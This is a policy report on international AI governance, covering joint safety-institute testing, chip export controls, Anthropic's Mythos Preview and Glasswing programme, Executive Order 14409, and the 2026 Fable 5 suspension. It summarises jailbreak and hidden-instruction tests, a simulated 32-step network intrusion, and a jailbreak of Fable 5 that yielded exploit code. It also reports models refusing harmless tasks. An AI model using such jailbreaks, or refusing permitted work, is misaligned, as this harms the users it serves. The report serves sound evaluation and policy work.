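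The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. Nobody audits the answers, and a company can't report a danger it has missed. Still, asking every company the same questions makes it easier to see which ones describe a safeguard in detail and which answer vaguely.

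The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, went further and wrote a treaty, its convention on AI. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign it, in September 2024. Governments that join must make sure public bodies, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments have more freedom in how they address other companies' use of AI. They must also consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban.

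Each party to the convention needs its own oversight body and must report to a conference of all the parties. But parties don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it doesn't cover national defence. It takes effect only after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, and had not done so by the end of 2025. The convention might eventually lead to more restrictions on how AI is used, but it would be little help to allies deciding whether to hold back a model that is good at hacking, because that is largely a question of national security.

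### The network of institutes and its joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, promised in Seoul, began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were the institutes or offices of Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the European Commission. In their *Mission Statement* (2024), they planned to work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of poorer countries, and to share results "as appropriate". The network did not require institutes to test any particular model or governments to act on the results.

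The network did at least produce some useful experiments. In the autumn of 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same public sets of questions. They wanted to find out whether three governments would get the same answer. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the network's report, gives these scores out of 100:

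| | School maths problems | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| **Singapore** | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| **Britain** | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| **United States** | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The scores on the maths problems at first differed by more than five points. The institutes compared their code and found that they had set different limits on answer length and had extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways. After they fixed this, the scores were close. The reading scores differed because the Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent longer improving their instructions, so it scored higher in their tests.

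Suppose the allies had agreed to restrict any model that scored at least 80 on the reading test. The United States would have restricted Llama, and Britain and Singapore would not have, even though all three had followed the agreement honestly. Nobody would restrict a model for being good at reading comprehension, but the same problem could arise with a test of hacking. Allies that want mutual recognition, where one government accepts another's tests as its own, would therefore need to agree on how hard the testers should try as well as on the score that triggers a restriction.

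The second joint test, led by Singapore's institute, compared models' safeguards across languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The institutes translated about 700 prompts from English into nine other languages and gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In some languages, including Cantonese, Malay and Swahili, a model might warn that a request was harmful but still give part of the instructions.

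These results come from a single run in each language, and few people checked the answers, so the exact differences mean little. But the exercise shows that allies can jointly test models in languages that a single government would find difficult to cover. A testing institute in Washington or London is unlikely to have enough people who can judge whether an answer in Telugu is dangerous.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the third test, which the network published in July 2025. It tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In one part, the institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, some hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page, and some were innocent but easy to do unsafely. One model passed about 46% of the tasks and the other about 23%.

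Those pass rates overstate how dangerous the models were, because a model also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't finish it. In English, the models failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. But incompetence could also make a model seem safer than it was. Canadian testers noticed that the models often started harmful tasks in Farsi but couldn't use the tools well enough to finish them. The testers expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

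The institutes also tried using two other models as judges. One disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient, for example classing a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Governments would like to automate tests because models come out faster than people can check them, but this error rate is too high for a test used to decide whether to take a model off the market.

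In the other part of the third test, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia's institute gave two open-weight models 119 practice hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. On about half of the 79 tasks in one set, each model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, which makes it hard to say what a model can do. If a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a network on each independent attempt, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but one who tries ten times has an 89% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Software faults in the test environment also affected 13% to 40% of the failed tasks, so the scores may be too low.

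### Did the summits build testing capacity?

*AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that the European Commission's AI Office could run tests of this kind by mid-2025. The Commission therefore had some practical experience before it gained the power to fine developers a year later. This supports the claim that non-binding agreements prepare governments for binding rules.

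It is less clear whether the agreements caused governments to build the institutes. The Atlantic Council lists British, American, Japanese and Singaporean institutes that opened after Bletchley, along with the EU's AI Office. But the American institute was part of the work on President Biden's executive order, and the EU needed an office to enforce the AI Act anyway. Bletchley may have had the most influence on countries without a broad AI law or a frontier developer of their own. The joint tests are stronger evidence that the agreements had an effect, because the three institutes probably would not have found the error in the maths scores working alone.

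The tests also gave the institutes no practice in the hardest part of pre-release review, which is persuading a developer to hand over an unreleased model and sharing a secret result with nine partners, because they mostly used open-weight models. In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, UK AISI reported that members agreed that evaluators should make their tests repeatable but had not settled what information to share. Canada's institute later suggested being open about methods but keeping dangerous test questions secret, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That is sensible, but an ally that can't see the questions can't repeat the test and has to trust whoever ran it.

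American interest in the network seems to have declined. The United States co-led the first joint test but is not listed among the participants in the second or third, although the hacking tests used code from the American safety institute, which was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described this as a change of focus and still listed the United States as a member. The network may have adopted a narrower, more technical mission to keep the United States in it. In 2026 it finished its first guidance on good testing, which was written for independent evaluators, not for governments deciding whether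 to restrict a model.

### Chip-making machines

The American government took a different approach to hardware. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It acted alone, which created the problem in the two-ally game. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research lost orders that Tokyo Electron, a Japanese rival, could have taken. The United States also had no company that could match ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Unless Japan and the Netherlands joined the controls, China could still buy much of the restricted equipment from them.

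Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed in January 2023 to join the United States in restricting exports of chipmaking equipment, though the three governments never published a text. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July, and the Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's machines in September. Neither country's rules named China. Each government issued and enforced its own licences, as under CoCom, the Cold War export-control committee, but this time no partner had a formal veto.

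The United States could put pressure on its partners because it claims authority over some foreign machines that contain American parts. In October 2023 it used this claim to control two older types of ASML machine that the Dutch rules had left out. In September 2024 the Dutch government brought them under its own rules, so ASML could apply for licences in The Hague instead of Washington. When the United States extended its claim to more foreign equipment that December, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands. An ally that matched the American rules could therefore keep control over its own exporters, which gave it a reason to join even if it doubted the policy.

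These controls changed what companies sold. ASML has never delivered one of its most advanced machines to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has withheld the export licence since 2019. The effect on China's chip industry was mixed. Chinese companies bought older machines while they still could, and China's share of ASML's machine sales roughly doubled in 2023. That August, Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip that SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, had made with older equipment. The controls made advanced chips slower and more expensive for China to produce, which may be all that a supply restriction can achieve against a large and determined buyer.

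### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to extend its control over the supply of AI chips to almost the whole world. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was meant to stop China from getting chips through other countries and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and its closest allies. The rule sorted countries into three groups.

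| | Countries | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Close allies** | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No national limit |
| **Middle group** | About 120, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 per country over three years, with several ways to get more |
| **Arms-embargoed countries** | China, Russia, Iran and about 20 others | Almost none |

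The 50,000 limit was for Nvidia's H100, a leading chip at the time. A country in the middle group could double its allowance by signing an agreement with the United States on security and export controls. Small orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year didn't count towards the limit. Cloud companies based in the United States or a close ally could also get general approval to build data centres in the middle group, but they could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one of those countries.

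The rule was also the first American export control on model weights. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. A company would have needed a licence to send such a model's weights abroad, with an exception for trusted companies in the close allies. The control also applied to models that foreign companies trained on American chips. It exempted published weights. It also exempted private models less capable than the best open-weight model, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a better one.

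This restricted possession of the model but not ordinary use. A hospital in Warsaw could still have sent questions to an American model in an American data centre, but the developer might have needed a licence to store a copy of the weights in Poland. The export controls of June 2026 went much further because they also covered access to hosted models.

Countries in the middle group objected strongly, especially American allies. Poland and Portugal belong to NATO, and Israel is one of America's closest military partners. The rule also split the EU, placing 10 members among the close allies and the other 17 in the middle group. Goods normally move freely within the EU, but a company moving restricted chips from Germany to Poland could have needed American permission. The European Commission said that the EU should be able to buy chips without limits and that it was an economic opportunity for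 the United States, not a security risk.

The administration could reply that most of these countries would never have reached their limits, and that an ally could raise its allowance by tightening its own controls. That is a fair point about 2025, but a government planning a large data centre would have had to think about 2030 and accept that Washington could change its allowance at any time. The excluded allies had no vote on the rule and no clear way into the first group.

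Nvidia and other American companies warned that the rule would push customers towards Chinese chips. This was a real long-term danger, but the immediate risk was small. In June 2025 a US Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and China wanted most of those for itself. As applied to the two-ally game, this meant that a country that stayed out had almost no other supplier.

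On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The administration said the rule would have held back American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. It preferred to negotiate with countries one at a time. That same week it announced plans for a very large data centre complex in the United Arab Emirates, which the rule had placed in its middle group.

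The rule shows that control over supply isn't enough on its own. The United States had more power over the market for AI chips than it ever had over machine tools or encryption, but couldn't keep the rule in place for four months after publishing it. The chip-equipment controls lasted longer, partly because only two allies had to give up sales, and both kept their own licensing systems.

Control over supply has changed behaviour, but so have other measures. The Seoul summit probably led some companies to write safety frameworks they would otherwise have written later or not at all, and the EU's AI Act affects foreign developers because they want to sell in Europe. But unlike any of the declarations, the chip-equipment controls made a government or a company give up something it badly wanted.

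### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition on the supply chains behind AI, at a meeting in Washington. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the founding declaration with the United States. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates took part but did not sign at the launch. Taiwan, the EU and Canada attended as guests.

The members declared that they would work together on everything from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres, and would depend less on suppliers that might use that dependence against them. They mostly meant China, which dominates the processing of several minerals that chipmakers need. The declaration is not legally binding, and nobody checks whether members keep to it. But it brought together countries with control over supply, such as South Korea, which makes most of the world's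 advanced memory chips, and Japan, which makes many of the chemicals and tools used in chipmaking.

Pax Silica's members had an easier choice than the countries in the Diffusion Rule's middle group, because it offered them investment and secure supplies without limiting what they could buy. But it also required less of them, since at its launch they did not agree on a common test for frontier models or a common rule on who could use those models.

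## Mythos Preview and voluntary review before release, April to June 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but, under what it called Project Glasswing, gave access to selected organisations that would use it to repair important software. Two months of argument in Washington followed, ending with Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

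Mythos Preview is easy to confuse with Mythos 5, one of the two later models in the June export-control case.

### Why officials changed their minds

The Trump administration had spent its first year removing AI rules and was in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic tried to bar the military from using its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

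On the day Anthropic announced the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell privately warned the heads of five large banks about it. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* objects that the meeting left no written record. If hackers later robbed one of the banks, a court might have to decide whether its directors had ignored a warning, and nobody could prove what the warning was. It recommends that regulators specify in advance what would justify such a meeting, such as a credible finding that a model is far better than earlier tools at discovering flaws.

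Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them, which is close to what the June order provided. Axios also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview, so officials could no longer treat the danger as one company's problem.

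Mythos Preview probably sped up this change more than it caused it. A source told Axios that one federal testing framework was already being developed before the model appeared (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. On 5 May, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Developers often give CAISI versions with fewer safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what the model itself can do.

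### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The best public evidence about the model came from UK AISI, which had built a practice network called The Last Ones that imitates a small company's computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To do so, it must explore the network, steal passwords, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar software operates. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the attack into 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, which the model attempts with standard hacking tools. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human about 20 hours. It let the models process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) in each attempt.

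AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, making it the first model to complete them all. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A second network, Cooling Tower, includes industrial equipment as well as ordinary office computers. Mythos Preview did not finish it, but it got stuck on the office computers, not the industrial equipment.

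AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%, and six in ten with a true rate between about 26% and 88%. The improvement on The Last Ones could therefore be luck, although the newer version also succeeded on Cooling Tower, which suggests that it was better.

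A low success rate can be enough for an attacker who gets many tries, but on a real network a failed attempt may alert someone who locks the attacker out. AISI's test networks had no defenders and little defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also started with network access that a real attacker would have to gain. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Many small hospitals and town councils may have weakly defended networks.

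### Project Glasswing at its launch

Glasswing had 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

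Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The makers of both programs had fixed these flaws before the announcement.

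Anthropic planned to offer models of this strength more widely once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous requests. It expected rivals to catch up within 6 to 18 months, according to the Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the Changing Institutional Economics of Bugs* (2026). By June its estimate was 6 to 12 months.

The government also influenced who got the model. On 30 April the administration blocked an expansion of Glasswing, according to the law firm Jones Walker. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after what it called close collaboration with the US government and others. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new group included suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

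### Whether defenders gain from a head start

Researchers who find a software flaw usually give its maker time to fix it, often 90 days, before publishing the details. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) points out that this protects people only while attackers don't know about the flaw, and that attackers with an equally good AI model can find it too. The paper models this as a race. An attacker has to find the flaw and write an attack, while the software's maker has to find it and write, test and ship a fix, which users then have to install.

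A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the order of access matters. Suppose every step takes four days, and a new model halves the time needed to find flaws and write code. People still need four days to test the fix and four to install it.

| Who has the new model | Attack ready | Users safe | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | Day 8 | Day 16 | 8 |
| **Both sides** | Day 4 | Day 12 | 8 |
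| **Only the software's maker** | Day 8 | Day 12 | 4 |

If attackers and defenders get the AI model at the same time, attacks and fixes both come sooner, but users are exposed for just as long. Landolt and colleagues used a much more detailed model of attack and defense and found the same ranking, with early release to defenders better than either public release or withholding the AI model from everyone. They took their estimates of each side's skills from a panel of language models, so the ranking is more believable than any exact figure.

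Evidence from Glasswing partly supports them. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the large American firms in the programme with Chinese and Russian technology firms that could not get the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

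The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell largely because the firms disclosed many more flaws, while the number exploited did not change. Mosk's data are good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, which was a real worry, but they are not evidence that there were fewer attacks. Anthropic also chose the firms, and the data can't show whether users installed the fixes.

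The strongest objection to Glasswing is that finding flaws was no longer the slow part. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He called it "a big problem" that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. Anthropic agreed that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck. Its partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones within weeks. Mosk found that firms fixed disclosed flaws at the usual speed, but this doesn't settle the matter because the partners had not yet disclosed most of theirs. A long list of unfixed flaws is also a target for theft.

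AISI also found a large improvement, in tests that don't depend on Anthropic's word. Schneier had earlier called the launch a publicity exercise in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. It was good publicity, and the partners were future paying customers.

Another objection is that a private company chose whom to protect. Mosk found that bug hunters outside the programme who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and moved to other companies' code, which may have benefited those companies. Small organisations are harder to help because, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes, defenders without the staff to check a model's findings can't use it even if it is available to them in principle. OpenAI tried a wider programme, in which defenders prove their identity to get a model with fewer restrictions on security work.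 *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports plans to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. A programme of that size helps more defenders but also gives attackers more accounts to steal.

On balance, a head start seems worth having for companies that can fix their own software and send the fix to millions of users automatically. It is much less useful to a hospital that runs old equipment and installs updates once a year. The head start was also short, since GPT-5.5 equalled the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones within about a month. Mythos Preview still led on a US government test of writing working attacks, scoring 57.2 to GPT-5.5's 40.7.

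### How far models advance while a law is in preparation

Lawmakers move more slowly than this. New York's RAISE Act will take effect about a year and a half after the legislature first passed it, and that leaves out the time spent drafting it. Suppose a law takes 24 months from first draft to enforcement. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *d* months, it grows meanwhile by a factor of

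2^(24/*d*).

Over two years, the length of tasks that models can do grows 64-fold if it doubles every 4 months, and about 11-fold if it doubles every 7 months. A law drafted for models that can do one-hour tasks would then apply to models that can do 64-hour or roughly 11-hour tasks.

Both doubling times come from data collected by METR, a non-profit that compares models with human experts on software tasks. Task length here means the time a human expert takes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of about 7 months for 2019 to 2025. AISI looked only at models since late 2024 and at tasks that they complete 80% of the time, and got 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. AISI's own hacking tasks give two more estimates.

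| Doubling time | Tasks and period | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| **8 months** | AISI's hacking tasks, as estimated in November 2025 | 8-fold |
| **7 months** | METR's software tasks, 2019 to 2025 | 11-fold |
| **4.7 months** | AISI's hacking tasks since late 2024, as estimated in February 2026 | 34-fold |
| **4 months** | METR's software tasks since late 2024, including Mythos Preview | 64-fold |

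Nobody knows which row to use for the next two years. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than AISI's trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster progress. Its tests were also becoming too easy to measure further progress. Only six of its hacking tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

Task length is not a measure of risk either, so a model that can do tasks 64 times as long will not necessarily cause 64 times as much damage. Some long tasks, such as rewriting an accounting program, are harmless, while a short program that exploits the right flaw can shut down a power station. The damage also depends on how many people want to attack and how well their targets defend themselves, and defenders get better models too. Risk may rise in jumps, for example when a model can first carry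 out a whole attack unaided.

The arithmetic is still a good argument against writing a fixed capability level into a statute. Lawmakers can avoid the problem by letting officials set the level and change it as models improve, though lawmakers then have less say over it. The American order left the level to officials.

### The draft Trump would not sign

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned the president and passed on fears that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing system and let China catch up. Trump said the order might get in the way of America's lead.

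The leaked draft, which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed in full, let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before other partners got it. The signed order reduced the maximum to 30 days. The rest of the section on frontier models is almost the same, including the clause that rules out mandatory licensing, so this reduction was the main concession to the order's opponents.

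Ninety days is a long time for a company to wait if its rivals don't. If task length doubles every four months, it grows by about 68% in 90 days and 19% in 30. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the 90-day wait was justified but doubted that CAISI had enough staff, since companies had recently released six models within three months. Some critics also worried that a long review would stop companies from sharing models with allied governments' testers, according to PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026). A shorter wait reduces that problem. Neither version specifies whether an institute such as UK AISI counts as one of the partners who must wait.

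Jones Walker argues in a later commentary that the cut shows the administration saw the review as a burden on competitiveness rather than a safeguard. That goes a little too far, because thirty days may be enough to measure what a model can do, and even 90 would not be enough to fix the thousands of flaws it might find. Mosk cites research on flaws that attackers were already using, which gives makers a strong reason to hurry. Fixes took a median of 9 days after detection of the attack, but a mean of 34 because some took much longer.

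### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Much of the signed text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns the government's own computers. Section 2 directs agencies to improve their defences and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse under the Treasury, where companies and agencies can coordinate the search for flaws and decide which to fix first. The clearinghouse may be the most useful part of the order, given the backlog of unfixed flaws.

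Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to set up the review of new models. Clause (a) requires a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models are covered after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. A model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

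Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the test and for foreign spies to learn what worries the NSA. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it equally to every company. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers, but the order doesn't mention sharing them with allies.

Under clause (b), developers who choose to take part can ask whether a model they are still building is covered. If it is, they can give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Some summaries, such as King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, wrongly describe the 30 days as coming before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no date for public release. A developer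 could give the government access on 1 September and trusted partners access on 1 October, then wait until the following spring to sell the model to everyone else, or never do so. Most of any head start for defenders would therefore come after the government's 30 days. A developer that offered the government only five days would still be within the framework.

Clause (b) also lets developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. Anthropic had chosen its launch partners for Glasswing, whereas the order would give officials a recognised part in such choices. Officials may know better than a company which water systems or banks most need protection. But the order doesn't define a trusted partner or set out how an organisation can apply, appeal or find out why it was left out. Just Security warns that the White House and a few large companies could use this to favour their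 friends and keep a model among themselves indefinitely. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* says the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers", a claim that published criteria would have made easier to believe.

Clause (c) rules out mandatory licensing, which Just Security notes Trump could not lawfully have created by executive order without a supporting statute. A government tester who found something alarming could therefore warn the developer but could not use the order to stop the release. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that officials would use a nominally voluntary scheme to gain control over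 much more than security.

In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein had answered both kinds of critic by arguing that without an agreed procedure, the government would still get access to models, but through private channels and on terms that changed from case to case. If a serious attack then happened, they wrote, the government would have to improvise under pressure and would probably overreach. Clause (c) offered limited protection against such overreach because it covers only Section 3 and does not affect the government's powers under other laws. Less than two weeks after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, on two models that Anthropic had already released.

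## The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a few Project Glasswing partners. By Friday night it had switched off both models everywhere.

According to accounts from Anthropic's side, the government had known the release was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cited a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told officials the date several times and heard no objection. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, as iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported.

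Other companies raised the alarm. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Between Thursday evening and Friday morning, Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials. Amazon's warning is harder to dismiss because it is a major investor in Anthropic and rents it computing power, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown. Amazon declined to discuss the calls.

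Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. When that failed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get an individually approved licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any country or providing either model to any foreign person. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to the letter as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). A breach could bring criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night but kept older ones such as Claude Opus 4.8 running.

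### Why Americans lost access too

Under the export rules, a foreign person is roughly any individual who is not an American citizen or permanent resident, or any company incorporated abroad. An American programmer could still legally use Fable 5 in her Seattle office, but her French colleague at the next desk, on a work visa, could not. Giving him controlled technology would be a deemed export, which the rules treat as an export to France even though nothing leaves the building.

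Anthropic had no quick way to tell the two programmers apart. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but not their citizenship, and a whole office may share one account. Greenberg Traurig pointed out that the restriction could also cover automated requests, such as those a company's software makes when it sends code to the model. Anthropic would have needed each business customer to check its employees, contractors and programs.

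Even a very accurate check for foreign users would have missed many of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Suppose 100 million of them were foreign and a check caught 99.9% of that group. The remaining 100,000 would still get access, and each could expose the company to penalties. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build even a crude check. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* called the order "tantamount to a blanket ban".

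This explanation is less convincing for Mythos 5. Anthropic already knew which organisations had it, and two weeks later the government restored access using a list of approved organisations. But the original partners had foreign employees too, and on 12 June the government had not approved any of them.

### What the jailbreak showed

Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The two sides disagreed about how much this mattered.

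David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reported his account that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that officials then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, but he refused. Sacks said the government acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. He also claimed it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", a much more serious finding than a list of flaws.

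Other officials gave different reasons. One told Axios that another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). In his letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models or obtain them through someone else. These worries could all be genuine, but they call for different remedies. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak, but it could not strengthen the government's networks and had no reliable way to keep out spies who lied about their identity.

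In July Jeffrey Kessler defended the decision before a House committee. He heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. If CAISI tested the jailbreak before the letter went out, the government's case was stronger than it looked, but the hearing produced no test results.

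Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the flaws were minor and already known. After working with the government and Amazon for more than two weeks, it reported that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor and said it had only unlocked help that the classifiers blocked out of caution.

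If Anthropic is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models. But Anthropic compared the models only on what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. With the same technique and a harder target, Fable 5 might have found something a weaker model would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, but outsiders can't tell how thoroughly it checked.

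Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Willison (2026) reported that the security expert Katie Moussouris had confirmed Anthropic's description of the jailbreak. Her confirmation does not support the comparison with other models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that more than a hundred technology and security executives had asked the government to lift the ban. Few of them had probably seen Amazon's report.

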